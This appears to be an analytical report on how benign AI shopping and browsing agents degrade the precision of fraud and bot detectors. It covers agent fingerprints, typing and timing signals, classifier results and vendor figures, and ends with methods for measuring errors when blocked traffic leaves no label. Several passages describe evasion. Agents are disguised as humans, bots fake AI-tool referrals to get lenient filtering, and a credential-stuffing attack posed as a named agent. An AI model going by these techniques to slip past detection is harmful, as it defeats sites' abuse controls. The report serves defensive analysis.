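Agents that run on the customer's computer mostly have the same fingerprint as that computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all had the same browser fingerprint on a Mac, and Fayolle and colleagues found that local agents often shared their TLS fingerprint with an ordinary person's Chrome. In Wang and colleagues' data, no agent shared a fingerprint with a student, but they warn against expecting this elsewhere because the students had used their own machines. Some agents offer settings meant to disguise automation, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these often made the agents easier to detect because the altered attributes contradicted one another.

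In Kang and colleagues' tests, requests from the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents also lacked a language preference and identified the browser as "headless", meaning it runs without a visible window. The researchers ran these companies' computer-use models directly, so the consumer products may send different headers.

Riskified's *Agentic commerce means detecting fraud with less data* describes the same loss in payments. It sorts the evidence about an order into interaction data (location, connection, device and behaviour), customer data (name, email, address) and order data (products, quantities, promo codes). When an agent buys, the interaction data vanish or become generic. Riskified has an interest in this argument, because it sells fraud detection and access to a network that fills the gap. But the loss itself is hard to dispute, because when an agent orders through a commerce protocol,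 no one loads a page and the shop has no mouse movements or fonts to record.

A missing value can also count against a customer. A model trained when only scripts left the device fields blank will have learned to treat blanks as a sign of abuse.

### Direct paths to checkout

People compare products, go back and get distracted, but an agent with a clear instruction has little reason to do any of this. *Agentic Browsing Breaks Sessions*, by the analytics company Snowplow, describes a customer who lands on a page and hands over to an agent, which then ignores the advertisements, the promotions and the route the site intends customers to follow. Snowplow gives no measurements, but Wang and colleagues saw similar behaviour at a smaller scale. In their trials, the pointer jumped straight to whatever the agent clicked, and Skyvern and Manus often moved the page instantly to the element they needed.

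Abusive traffic is also typically direct. Someone testing stolen cards goes straight to the payment form, and a credential-stuffing script goes straight to the login page. Cequence (2026), a security firm, reports a case in which agent-driven clients logged in without first establishing a normal browsing session. That signal accounted for 3.09 million of its 3.51 million blocks, or 88%. The signal is strong evidence that a client is software, but a customer's own program that logs in directly would trigger it too.

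### Timing between actions

Agents enter text far faster than people. Wang and colleagues measured an average gap between keystrokes of 9.5 milliseconds for Skyvern, 5.3 for Browser Use and 1.4 for Manus. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted whole passages, and Claude for Chrome normally filled in a field in one step. Any of these agents could trigger the rule that flags long forms filled in within half a second.

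Agents are slow between actions because the model has to generate the next one. Akamai found gaps of two to three seconds in agents' mouse activity. Kang and colleagues saw ChatGPT's agent send requests in short bursts separated by long pauses, and 7 of its 30 trials took about 700 seconds. The agents in Wang and colleagues' tests typically finished a task within three minutes, although Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight.

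Whether a rule flags an agent therefore depends on what the rule times. A rule that times the whole visit may not flag an agent, while one that times a single form or the interval between keystrokes will. An operator who wants fewer false positives from agents can look first at rules that time forms or keystrokes.

A server can log request timing without running any script in the browser, but timing is a poor way to recognise people. Kang and colleagues' classifier identified the visitor correctly 85.7% of the time from timing alone, but it did worst on people. Its F1 score for people, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.54, while most crawlers and agents scored above 0.75.

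### How well classifiers recognise agents

Classifiers that combined such features made almost no mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained them on 80% of the records to identify each visitor as one of the seven agents or a person, then tested them on the rest. They also left one of the three tasks out of training to see whether the classifiers would work on an unfamiliar kind of page. The F1 scores in the table measure how well the classifiers identified visitors, not how well they caught abuse.

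| Test | Browser features | Behavioural features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks in training | 0.82 | 0.9994 | 1.00 |
| Forum left out | not tested | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Shopping left out | not tested | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking left out | not tested | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Browser features did worst because several agents shared fingerprints. Behavioural features were nearly perfect on familiar pages but much weaker on unfamiliar ones, since different pages call for different scrolling and typing. A vendor's accuracy figure from one site may therefore not hold on another. Behavioural data also takes time to collect. The score levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of features and after about three minutes with behaviour alone, by which time many agents had finished.

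The perfect score is based on only about 109 human records, a fifth of 546. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the classifier would mistake almost 19,000 of the 690,000 benign human sessions in Case B for agents each day. The true uncertainty is larger, because each student contributed several records and undergraduates are a narrow sample of customers. People who rely on password managers or autofill, for instance, also enter text without typing it.

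Fayolle and colleagues reached 99.3% accuracy by combining every kind of evidence. Used alone, browser attributes gave 93.1%, addresses 59.6% and TLS fingerprints 45.4%. Their human visits came from two of their own Linux computers, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those two machines. Kang and colleagues reached 100% from behaviour alone, but all 30 participants used a laptop belonging to the researchers. By the same calculation as before, no errors in 30 cases is compatible with an error rate as high as 9.5%. They did not test later versions of the agents either, and expect accuracy to fall as agents change.

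Wang and colleagues also compared their classifier, FP-Agent, with two of Cloudflare's free controls, one for named AI crawlers and assistants and one that blocks AI bots generally. When they sent the seven agents to their site, FP-Agent recognised all of them. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which had probably identified itself, since it is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. The comparison covers only free controls, and it favours FP-Agent, which was trained on the same agents doing the same tasks.

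The result is awkward for a shop that welcomes agents, because these settings turn away customers whose agents identify themselves and admit the rest. An auditor could also misread the logs. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, whose agents still completed their tasks. An auditor who counted the blocked names would conclude that Cloudflare had stopped four agents when it had stopped one.

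### Which people look like agents

Agents produce very few mouse events, too few for a model that needs a long record of movement. For its telemetry study, Akamai instead trained a transformer, the type of model behind AI chatbots, to read mouse events as a sequence. The order and rhythm of just a few events can distinguish an agent's sparse, purposeful movements from a person's wandering ones.

The people the model mistook for agents had typically visited a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai expects that adding the average and spread of the pauses between events would correct some of these errors. That should help with sessions of moderate length, but a visitor who clicks once leaves hardly any pauses to measure.

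If an operator adds an agent detector to an abuse detector and challenges everything that looks like an agent, these mistakes will create extra false positives among the site's most decisive customers, such as someone who follows a link in an email and buys the one thing it advertises.

### Agents that pass as people

An agent running in the customer's own browser, on their home connection, may score below the threshold and cause no false positive. The site's precision and queue then don't change, but the signals the detector relies on still lose value.

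Suppose that on the invented site 80% of abusive desktop sessions show no continuous mouse movement, compared with 2% of people's, so the sign is 40 times as common in abuse. Then agents come to make up 30% of benign desktop sessions, and none of them moves the mouse continuously. Now 31.4% of benign desktop sessions show the sign, and it is only about 2.5 times as common in abuse. The sign becomes weaker evidence of abuse even if the agents' ordinary addresses and browsers keep their scores too low for the detector to flag any of them.

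When the team retrains the model on recent traffic, the model gives the mouse signal much less weight and starts to miss some abusive sessions that it used to catch mainly through that signal. A team that keeps the old weights avoids this loss for now, but it will flag any agent that lacks the reassuring address or browser.

The size of the effect depends on how many agents lack mouse movement. Wang and colleagues saw only jumps from one click to the next. Kang and colleagues measured mouse paths of more than 150 pixels for the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents on one page. Both findings can be true because path length can include jumps. A detector that uses total distance could therefore mistake these agents for people when one that uses the shape of the path would not.

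Evidence that a person is present becomes less useful in the same way. A residential IP address and a familiar browser have usually lowered a visitor's risk score. An agent running in a customer's browser now gets the same lower score, no matter who is instructing it.

Some sessions contain both a person and an agent. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe early results from Precursor, a Cloudflare product that analyses behaviour throughout a visit. It made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 sites in 24 hours. They found that behaviour often shifted from human to agent and back, though they give no figure. A shopper might browse for ten minutes and leave the checkout to an assistant. A detector that checks only at the start will miss the change, while one that checks continuously will detect a sudden switch in typing and mouse use, which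 can also mean that a thief has taken over a logged-in account.

### Recognising an agent does not reveal abuse

Even a perfect agent detector would be a poor abuse detector on a site with many benign agents. Suppose software carries out 8,000 of the 10,000 abusive sessions in Case B and people carry out the rest. A detector that flagged every automated session and no human ones would flag those 8,000 along with the 300,000 benign agents. Its precision would be 2.6%, and it would miss the 2,000 abusive sessions run by people.

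Behavior within a session can be better evidence. Arkose Labs, a bot-detection firm, monitored an education platform's exams for two weeks and identified roughly 15,000 agent sessions and more than 1,200 exams attempted with agentic browsers. It classed nearly 29% of those exams as anomalous, mainly because answers arrived in bursts of under 100 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to read the question. In the typical anomalous exam, about two-thirds of the questions showed the problem. Some students alternated with the agent, using it for the hard questions. Whether the remaining 71% were legitimate depends on the exam's rules, since a platform might allow an agent to help a disabled student navigate but not to choose answers.

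Lee and Elmore likewise argue that sites should judge visitors by what they do rather than whether they are human, to avoid blocking wanted activity. HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Detection* (2026) recommends acting on intent and impact. Both companies sell tools for this, but the arithmetic supports their advice. Some of the evidence that remains useful concerns outcomes, such as how many cards a visitor has tried or whether the cardholder later disputes the order.

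## What deployed fraud and bot systems report

No company appears to have published its detector's precision before and after benign agents arrived. Fraud and bot-detection firms publish other figures, such as the fraud rate among agents' purchases or the share of agent sessions that look risky, but each provides only part of what is needed to calculate precision. Most of these firms also have a commercial interest in the subject, because the spread of agents makes their products easier to sell.

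### Purchases made with Stripe's tokens

Payment firms have the best evidence about outcomes, because cardholders dispute charges they did not make. Sadanani, who works on agent payments at Stripe, writes in *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce* that fraud has been "near zero" since the company launched its Agentic Commerce Suite with retailers such as Coach, Kate Spade and Ashley Furniture.

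In this system, an agent pays with a Shared Payment Token, which lets it charge the customer's chosen payment method with permission and without seeing the card details. Stripe has no person at a screen to observe, so it relies on what it knows about the customer and the card from other businesses on its network. It often has this information even when the buyer is new to a particular shop.

Sadanani doesn't say how many purchases the near-zero fraud rate is based on. Even if 1,000 such purchases had included no fraud, the true rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, three times the 1 in 1,000 that Stripe has reported for payments in general. Stripe would need about 3,000 purchases without fraud to show that this channel is safer than average.

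The product range may also explain some of the result. Sadanani advises sellers to start with a small set of straightforward products that ship to the buyer's home, and URBN, the owner of Urban Outfitters, began with dresses and denim. Someone using a stolen card to buy goods for resale has less to choose from in a limited range than in a full catalogue. The suite was also less than six months old when Sadanani wrote, so disputes over the newest orders may not yet have arrived.

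A detector's precision falls when fraud is rare. Suppose that on the invented site 1 in 10,000 sessions in an agent channel is abusive, and the detector keeps its 90% recall and its 0.5% false positive rate. Only 1.8% of its flags would be correct. To reach the same precision as the rest of the site, a channel with almost no fraud needs a much lower false positive rate, and Stripe has not published its rate for agent purchases. Sadanani describes one way that false positives arise, in which an agent confirms an order to the customer and the seller's older system then rejects it after a fraud check.

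### Traffic that AI tools refer

Riskified, a fraud-prevention firm, reported what looks like the opposite result. In the third quarter of 2025, shopping traffic from AI tools was 1.1 to 1.7 times as risky as traffic from search engines, according to SecurityBrief. Merchants' orders from those tools had tripled since the start of the year. Riskified reported higher ratios for some merchants, putting AI-referred traffic at 2.3 times the fraud risk of Google search traffic for one ticket seller and 1.8 times for one electronics shop, according to Ynetnews' *Stopping fraud in the age of AI shopping agents*.

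Stripe counted purchases that an agent paid for with a token, at sellers that had connected their catalogues to its system, while Riskified counted visitors who arrived from an AI tool. Many of these visitors asked a chatbot for a recommendation, followed the link and paid in their own browser, so Riskified's traffic may contain few agents.

Some traffic that appears to be referred by AI tools may not come from them at all. A browser reports the page it came from in the referer header, and whoever controls the browser can write anything there. Bot developers fake referrals from ChatGPT because many security filters treat such visitors leniently, according to Security Boulevard (2026). Half the visits it examined came from computers running Linux, although they used home internet connections, where few shoppers have Linux. If abusers fake these referrals, AI-referred traffic will look riskier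 than the visitors AI tools actually send.

The two findings are compatible even without these differences, because Riskified published ratios and Stripe described an absolute fraud rate. If 0.1% of payments from search visitors were fraudulent, 1.7 times that would be 0.17%, which many people would also call near zero.

The higher risk would raise precision if the detector's error rates stayed the same. If 1.7% of sessions in one part of the invented site were abusive, against 1% elsewhere, 76% of the flags there would be correct instead of 64.5%. Before tightening the threshold for AI traffic because it is reported to be riskier, an operator needs to know how often the detector flags the benign part of that traffic, and neither company has published that.

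Stripe has since built a tool for ordinary checkout pages, which both agents and abusers use. In *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, Bakouch explains that Radar now gives each payment on Stripe's hosted checkout a bot score, an estimate of how likely it is that a malicious bot made the payment. Bakouch suggests using the score to block automated purchases of limited-edition goods or to send rapid series of orders for review.

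Bakouch gives no accuracy figures for the bot score. The same post reports that another new product, fraud models that Stripe customises for individual businesses, catches at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false positives. An auditor would want the same two figures for the bot score, with separate false positive rates for people and agents.

Stripe's token result also applies to a shrinking part of the market, because most agent orders that Forter counts now come through shops' ordinary pages.

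### Merchants' estimates of their own errors

The broadest survey of merchants is Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), which the Merchant Risk Council (2026), an association of payment and fraud professionals, released in March. The research firm B2B International surveyed 1,278 people who manage online payments and fraud for merchants in 37 countries. Visa co-sponsored the survey and sells fraud-prevention tools.

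Visa has published two summaries of the survey that seem to conflict, but both match it because they refer to different measures. Visa's *Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric* reports that overall fraud declined for the second year in a row while false positives kept rising. Another Visa page reports that the average fraud rate by order has risen to 3.5%.

| Measure | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
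|---|---|---|
| Average number of fraud types a merchant experienced in a year | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Merchants that experienced real-time payment fraud | 45% | 38% |
| Merchants that experienced coupon or discount abuse | 32% | 25% |
| Merchants that experienced re-shipping fraud | 22% | 15% |
| Accepted orders that turned out to be fraudulent | 3.0% | 3.5% |

The first four rows show how many merchants experienced each kind of fraud. The last row shows how much fraud got through at the average merchant, and it is the only one an operator could use in a precision calculation. A merchant that experienced three kinds of fraud instead of four could still have lost more orders to fraud.

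Merchants may also have reported fewer types of fraud partly because they monitored less. They reported less fraud monitoring at every stage of a customer's visit, but the survey results don't show whether less fraud led to less monitoring or less monitoring hid some of the fraud. Members of the Merchant Risk Council, who monitor checkouts more closely than other large merchants, experienced an average of 5.2 types of fraud, compared with 3.8 for the others, but had lower fraud rates.

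Most merchants (65%) estimated that 2% to 10% of orders were false positives, with most of those estimates towards the lower end. The share choosing 2% to 5% rose from the year before, while the share choosing less than 2% fell. Council members reported much lower rates, with 41% below 2%, while 44% of other large merchants reported rates above 5%.

These are guesses, because a merchant that declines an order seldom finds out whether it was genuine unless the customer complains or the merchant lets some suspicious orders through as a test. The question asked for a rate "on eCommerce orders", which most people would read as a share of all orders, but a respondent could have given the share of declined orders that were genuine.

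The range is so wide that precision is almost unknown. Suppose a merchant catches half of all fraudulent orders, and 3.5% of the orders it accepts are fraudulent. Its precision would be 64% if its false positive rate were 2%, but only 25% if the rate were 10%.

The rise in false positives probably has little to do with agents. The interviews took place in November and December 2025, before the growth of 2026, when 19% of merchants had a way to accept payments from agents. The sample had also changed, with merchants added in Europe and Latin America and a smaller share from North America and Asia-Pacific. North American merchants reject fewer orders than others, so a sample with fewer of them would show more rejections, and perhaps more false positives, even if no merchant had changed its behaviour.

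The survey does contain one number close to precision, the share of manually reviewed orders that merchants decline. Merchants review an average of 21% of orders by hand, down from 25% in 2024, and decline 18% of those, which is the share that is fraudulent if the reviewers judge correctly. Some merchants review orders routinely, so not all reviewed orders were flagged. The decline rate has stayed about the same for years, which makes it a useful baseline. It should fall in later editions if benign agents begin to fill review queues.

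A second survey gives similar error rates. PYMNTS's *Nine Out of Ten Firms Struggle to Manage Bot Traffic* (2026) covers a survey of 350 risk, fraud and compliance managers, conducted with Trulioo, which sells identity checks. Firms with annual revenue of $50 million to $250 million reported a false positive rate of 2.7%, and large enterprises reported a higher rate. More than nine in ten large enterprises were nevertheless confident that they could tell harmful bots from helpful ones.

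Both surveys give rates at least twenty times the 0.1% that Stripe reported for Radar. Part of the gap arises because Stripe counted legitimate payments that one system blocked, whereas a merchant may also count orders that its own rules, its reviewers or the customer's bank turned down. An operator who plans the whole site's review queue from a vendor's 0.1% figure will probably need more reviewers than planned.

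### Agent sessions that look risky

Bot-management firms see agents earlier in the visit, at logins, registrations and checkouts. Arkose Labs, whose study of online exams appeared earlier, also reported on traffic from July to September 2026 at its customers in banking, gaming, technology and travel. Lagonsin (2026) gives the main results in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*.

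Arkose found that 96.8% of sessions from Instinct, a personal AI agent that uses techniques common among abusers, looked medium or high risk, but it linked none of them to an attack. The 96.8% is the closest figure to a published false positive rate for an agent. Arkose also linked no sessions from Meta's Muse to an attack.

A session can be given a risk level without being flagged, and Lagonsin's account doesn't give the number of sessions or how many of them Arkose's customers blocked. Arkose also judged both the risk and the absence of attacks, so any abuse it missed would count as benign. Still, the figure is far above the 20% assumed for agents on the invented site. If that site flagged every medium-risk or high-risk session, about 4,200 Instinct sessions a day, or 0.4% of the site's traffic, would be enough to make half of its flags wrong.

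Arkose's totals also allow a rough estimate of how much weaker automation has become as a sign of abuse. Arkose classed 7.9% of sessions from known bots and 77.4% of sessions from AI agents as legitimate. A rule that flagged every known bot would therefore be right at most 92.1% of the time, and a rule that flagged every AI agent at most 22.6% of the time. If known bots and AI agents each made up half of automated traffic, a rule that flagged all of it would be right at most about 57% of the time. These are upper limits because sessions that Arkose did not class as legitimate may be unexplained rather than abusive.

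The damage also depends on the page. Arkose identified 70.5% of registration sessions as attempts to open fake accounts, though other sites will probably see a smaller share, because Arkose's customers buy protection in response to attacks. Even a weak detector has high precision where abuse is that common. The invented site's detector in Case B had a precision of 12.4% at a prevalence of 1%, but with the same error rates its precision would be 97% at a prevalence of 70.5%. An operator can therefore expect agents to cause the most trouble at steps where abuse is rare, such as browsing or adding goods to a cart, and less at sign-up.

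Only 2.3% of the legitimate agent sessions that Arkose saw disclosed a verified identity, and Muse looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. In October 2026, Resemble AI, which sells detection software, reported a test of agents built to hide their automation. Six widely used bot tools recognised between 3.1% and 14.8% of them, and the company's own new model recognised at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company did not publish how many sessions it tested or how often its model mistakes a person for an agent. The missing error rate matters because a model that called every visitor an agent would score 100%.

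Many sites have little detection to degrade. DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through, according to *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026). DataDome sells the protection these sites lack, but the test is simple. A site that stops no automation has no false positives from agents and no recall against scripted abuse. The figures from Arkose and its competitors come from the minority of sites that pay for detection.

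Semafor's *The rise of AI agents is jamming up security firms* (2026) describes a similar change in phone and video calls. Security firms used to decline requests to transfer money or share information when they detected an AI on the call, because they took it to be a scammer. Personal agents now pay tuition fees and gather health records for their users, so detecting an AI is no longer enough to identify a scam.

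### A telecom carrier and a marketplace

Cequence published three cases in 2026 in which the same kind of evidence led to very different outcomes. It has a commercial interest in all three. Its customers include two of the three largest US telecom carriers, and Cequence (2026) classes 37% of the roughly 60 billion interactions it analyses for telecom companies each month as malicious or abusive.

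*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a large carrier's sites the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software signed in, passed the extra security check after the password, read bills, looked up trade-in offers and put phones in the cart. It presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser throughout.

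A browser update exposed the automated traffic. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while the share of the automated traffic using it rose from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. One operator was evidently updating a large set of cloud browsers at once.

Cequence scored more than 270,000 of these transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring. Judging automation separately from malice prevented many likely false positives. The browser versions showed only that the traffic had a single operator, and a criminal who rented cloud browsers would have produced the same pattern. The better evidence of consent is that the software passed the second security check, which usually requires a code from the account holder. But thieves sometimes trick people into handing over such codes, and Pogorelec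 doesn't mention any later check for customer complaints.

In the second case, a credential-stuffing attack falsely used the name of a popular consumer agent. Over one week in October, it made 414,210 visits to an online marketplace, all of which went to the sign-in page and ended in an error. That was about one and a half times as many visits as Cequence counted from all genuine agents across five industries that week.

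A marketplace that admitted this agent by name would have seen fewer flags and, for a while, fewer false positives, but it would also have let in the whole attack. Even if every genuine agent in Cequence's count had announced itself, about 60% of the visits under an agent's name would have been credential stuffing. That figure comes from one bad week at one site, but it shows that a name anyone can copy is weak evidence that a visit is genuine.

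The two streams behaved completely differently. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits from mid-October, 85% read pages or compared products, and about one in seven booked, bought, signed in or managed an account. A stream that visits only the sign-in page and fails on every attempt looks like neither group. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account.

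### When the blocked software belongs to customers

In the third case, Cequence recorded 3.51 million blocked logins over 31 days at a global consumer brand, from clients that skipped the normal browsing session. Pogorelec reports that about 82% of the attempts had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection, so security firms are likely to cite the case as a failure of bot scores.

According to Cequence's own June account, *When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, 2026), the login attempts came from an open-source library that let AI assistants, home automation systems and custom agents sign in for real account holders and fetch their health and fitness data. The library had begun as a convenience tool, and hundreds of thousands of people were using software built on it.

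Harrell, a marketing director at Cequence, argues that the users' intentions make no difference to security. The logins used the platform's computing capacity, with blocks peaking at 241,000 in one day, and opened a route to sensitive data with no person present. Both are legitimate reasons for a company to forbid such access.

Whether the bot score failed depends on that policy, and the logs would be identical either way. If the platform forbids unofficial software, the score missed 82% of the abuse, a recall of about 18% at Harrell's threshold. If the platform allowed customers to use it, the low scores would have been right for those 82%, about 2.9 million attempts, and the behavioural system would have produced 3.51 million false positives in a month.

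The total of 3.51 million attempts could come from a much smaller number of customers, because software often retries after a failed login. 118 distinct fingerprints accounted for most of the blocks, as one would expect when many people run the same library.

Users of the fitness service Garmin Connect have described a similar conflict. Garth, a library that let people's own programs read their Garmin data, had more than 350,000 downloads a month when its maintainers abandoned it because Garmin had changed how logins work. Harrell doesn't name the platform or the library, so the two cases may be unrelated.

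In a Garmin forum thread titled *Persistent 429 on API login*, a user building a personal training planner reported that a few failed logins during set-up had led to more than 48 hours of refusals. The account still worked on the website and in the mobile app, so only the planner was locked out. A password thief would also produce repeated failed logins, so almost any policy would have limited them. In another thread, *TLS fingerprinting blocks third-party clients*, users objected that Garmin was controlling access to their own data and asked for an official way to connect personal software. One wrote that a login that worked at home failed from a commercial cloud host, whose addresses were blocked.

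These forum posts are one-sided and unverified, but they describe possible false positives that a company's statistics leave out. Each refusal counted as a successful block unless someone at the company later relabelled it. A customer whose tool stops working may complain in a forum or give up, and either way the fraud team doesn't record a false positive.

### Shared addresses before agents

Many security rules were based on the assumption that one IP address meant one customer, and benign traffic broke that assumption before agents did. IPv4 addresses ran short in the early 2010s, and many internet providers, especially mobile networks, began putting hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind a single address, a practice called carrier-grade network address translation.

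Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, measured the effect on Cloudflare's network. They trained a classifier on more than 200,000 addresses known to be shared in this way, about 180,000 used by virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies, and almost 900,000 used by single subscribers. It assigned addresses to the right group 98% of the time, which let them compare how websites treated shared and unshared addresses.

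Websites using Cloudflare rate-limited shared addresses three times as often as other addresses. Cloudflare's bot scores did not explain the difference. The median share of requests labelled as bots was 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for the rest, and the average was 7% for shared addresses and 13.1% for the rest. The average was higher for unshared addresses because some of them belong to servers that send only automated traffic.

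Suppose a rule slows any address that sends more than 100 requests a minute, and each customer sends two. If 200 customers share an address, it sends 400 requests a minute and the rule slows every customer, though none has done anything unusual. A cloud service that runs many customers' agents from a few addresses will trigger the same rule.

Giotsas and Fayed concluded that Cloudflare's bot detection, which combines many signals, had withstood the change, while customers' address-based rules had not. Their evidence for the first conclusion is weaker. Similar bot shares suggest that the score does not penalise shared addresses, but they had no independent record of which requests came from bots. The threefold difference in rate limiting is measured per address, and busier addresses should be limited somewhat more often, so it is not an exact measure of how often any one subscriber is slowed.

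The harm also varied by region. Countries in Africa and South Asia have the most internet users per IP address, so such rules are most likely to slow customers there. A site's overall false positive rate could look acceptable even when one region's was several times higher.

The problem was already known in 2015, when Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, warned that blocking one shared address might affect a provider's entire subscriber base. Giotsas and Fayed still found the threefold difference in data from around the end of 2024. Operators therefore have reason to check their old rules about automation rather than expect them to disappear on their own now that agents are common.

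Anonymity networks such as Tor and commercial VPNs also put many users behind a few addresses, but people choose to use them, including abusers who want to hide, so a high rate of abuse from those addresses may be real. Mobile subscribers and customers of a cloud agent, by contrast, share addresses because their provider set it up that way.

The shift to online shopping during the 2020 pandemic lockdowns is a looser comparison. Many people opened accounts for the first time, and a rule that distrusts accounts without a history would have treated them as riskier than regular customers. That problem shrinks as new customers place good orders and build a history. An agent that connects from a data centre and types at machine speed will look the same on its hundredth order as on its first, unless the detector gives weight to the history of the customer the agent is ordering for.

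## Measuring errors when blocked traffic leaves no label

When a site blocks a payment, the cardholder never sees a charge and has nothing to dispute. When it blocks a login or a page, the visitor neither buys nor steals anything. In both cases the operator never learns whether the block was right. Missed fraud does come to light, because it eventually produces a complaint. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), a study of payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, describes the same asymmetry. Researchers call it the selective-labels problem, where a label is the record of whether a case was truly abusive. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in 2017.

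On the invented site in Case B, the only abuse that produces complaints is the 1,000 sessions a day that the detector misses. That number was the same before the agents arrived, so complaints don't reveal that precision has fallen from 64.5% to 12.4%.

The missing labels can outnumber the known ones. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, assembled eBay payments from February 2026 to train a fraud model. They had 2.06 million approved payments with a known outcome and 3.91 million blocked payments without one. (They may have sampled the two groups at different rates, so this is not necessarily eBay's block rate.)

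Labels for approved payments come late. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a card system in which the bank blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Shops and their payment companies wait longer because they need the cardholder's formal dispute. The problem is worse for abuse with no cardholder to complain. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports delays of weeks to months, and in one of its two cases the labels were only about 10% complete.

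Better analysis of the logs can't make up for the missing labels. Deng (2026) proves this in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* with two hypothetical sites that have the same scores, traffic and old labels. Every automatic decision made today is right at the first site and wrong at the second, but their logs are identical, so no calculation from the logs can tell them apart. An operator needs either fresh labels or an assumption about how fast error rates can change.

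### Late and partial labels in card fraud

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of such labels on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. In the system they modelled, fixed rules reject some payments. The system authorises the rest, scores them and sends the riskiest to investigators, who phone the cardholder and record whether the payment was genuine. The other payments have no label until the customer disputes them or enough time passes for the company to count them as genuine, so a fraud that the customer overlooks enters the training data as genuine.

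The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week late. They trained the same type of model on different sets of labels. The table gives results for the larger of their two datasets, 54.8 million payments from 2014 and 2015. The last column is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random fraudulent payment above a random genuine one.

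| Labels used for training | Checked cards that were fraudulent | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 25% | 0.94 |
| Investigators' verdicts only | 32% | 0.87 |
| Both, mixed in one model | 25% | 0.91 |
| Both, in two models whose scores are averaged | 37% | 0.94 |
| Every label with no delay (impossible in practice) | 30% | 0.96 |

Training on recent verdicts made the alerts more precise, but the model trained only on them was the worst at ranking payments in general, because its training data covered only cards that an earlier model had flagged. A team that retrains its detector only on reviewed flags has the same problem with agents, because it learns nothing about the ones the detector lets through.

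Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct the bias by giving more weight to payments that had been unlikely to reach an investigator. Precision fell from 32% to 26%, although a different type of model may explain part of the drop. They attributed the drop to the close link between a payment's chance of review and its chance of being fraudulent, which caused the correction to give less weight to the payments most likely to be fraudulent. The same correction worked when they drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500.

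### Releasing flagged cases at random

Operators can create that kind of randomness themselves. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Michael Manapat explained how Stripe did it. He began with a hypothetical company that trains a fraud model, deploys it, and does the same a year later with the same method, but gets much worse results. Manapat argued that a drop this large happens because the first model blocked the obvious fraud and so removed it from the second model's training data, not because fraudsters adapted. His colleague Leela Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, described the result as new models that "forget" how to detect that fraud.

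The remedy is random pass-through, which means letting a small random sample of flagged cases proceed. It works as follows:

1. Decide what counts as one case. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, and those attempts are not independent, so the operator should release or block the whole session.
2. Give each flagged case a probability of release, based on its score. Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and release the case if the number is below that probability.
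3. Record the score, the release probability, the detector's original decision and what the site actually did.
4. Wait for the outcome. Manapat allowed 60 days for card disputes.
5. Weight each case that proceeded by one divided by its probability of proceeding. Unflagged cases always proceed, so they have a weight of 1. A flagged case released with a probability of 5% has a weight of 20, because it stands for itself and 19 similar cases that stayed blocked.
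6. Calculate precision and recall from the weights instead of the counts.

In Manapat's hypothetical example, a system scores 1,000,000 payments and flags 100,000. It releases 5% of the flagged payments, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is 80%. Multiplying the 4,000 by 20 gives an estimated 80,000 frauds among all the flagged payments. Another 10,000 frauds go unflagged, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

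With the same records, a team can also test thresholds it has never used. Suppose four payments went through. One genuine and one fraudulent payment scored below the threshold of 50 and have a weight of 1 each. Another genuine payment scored in the fifties and has a weight of 4, and another fraudulent one scored 65 and has a weight of 5. At the current threshold, five of the nine flagged units of weight are fraudulent, so precision is 56%. Raising the threshold to 62 would increase precision to 100%. Recall would stay at 83%, because the detector would still catch five of the six fraudulent units. A real decision would need far more than four payments, but the method is the same.

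In Case B the detector makes 72,450 flags a day. Releasing 1% of them gives about 725 cases, and some 90 of these turn out to be abusive, for an estimated precision of 12.4%. The 95% margin of error for a proportion p in a sample of n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.4 percentage points here. A week of releases narrows it to 0.9 points. The day's 90 abusive cases represent about 9,000 among all flags. With the 1,000 missed sessions, that gives an estimated recall of 90%, plus or minus about two points.

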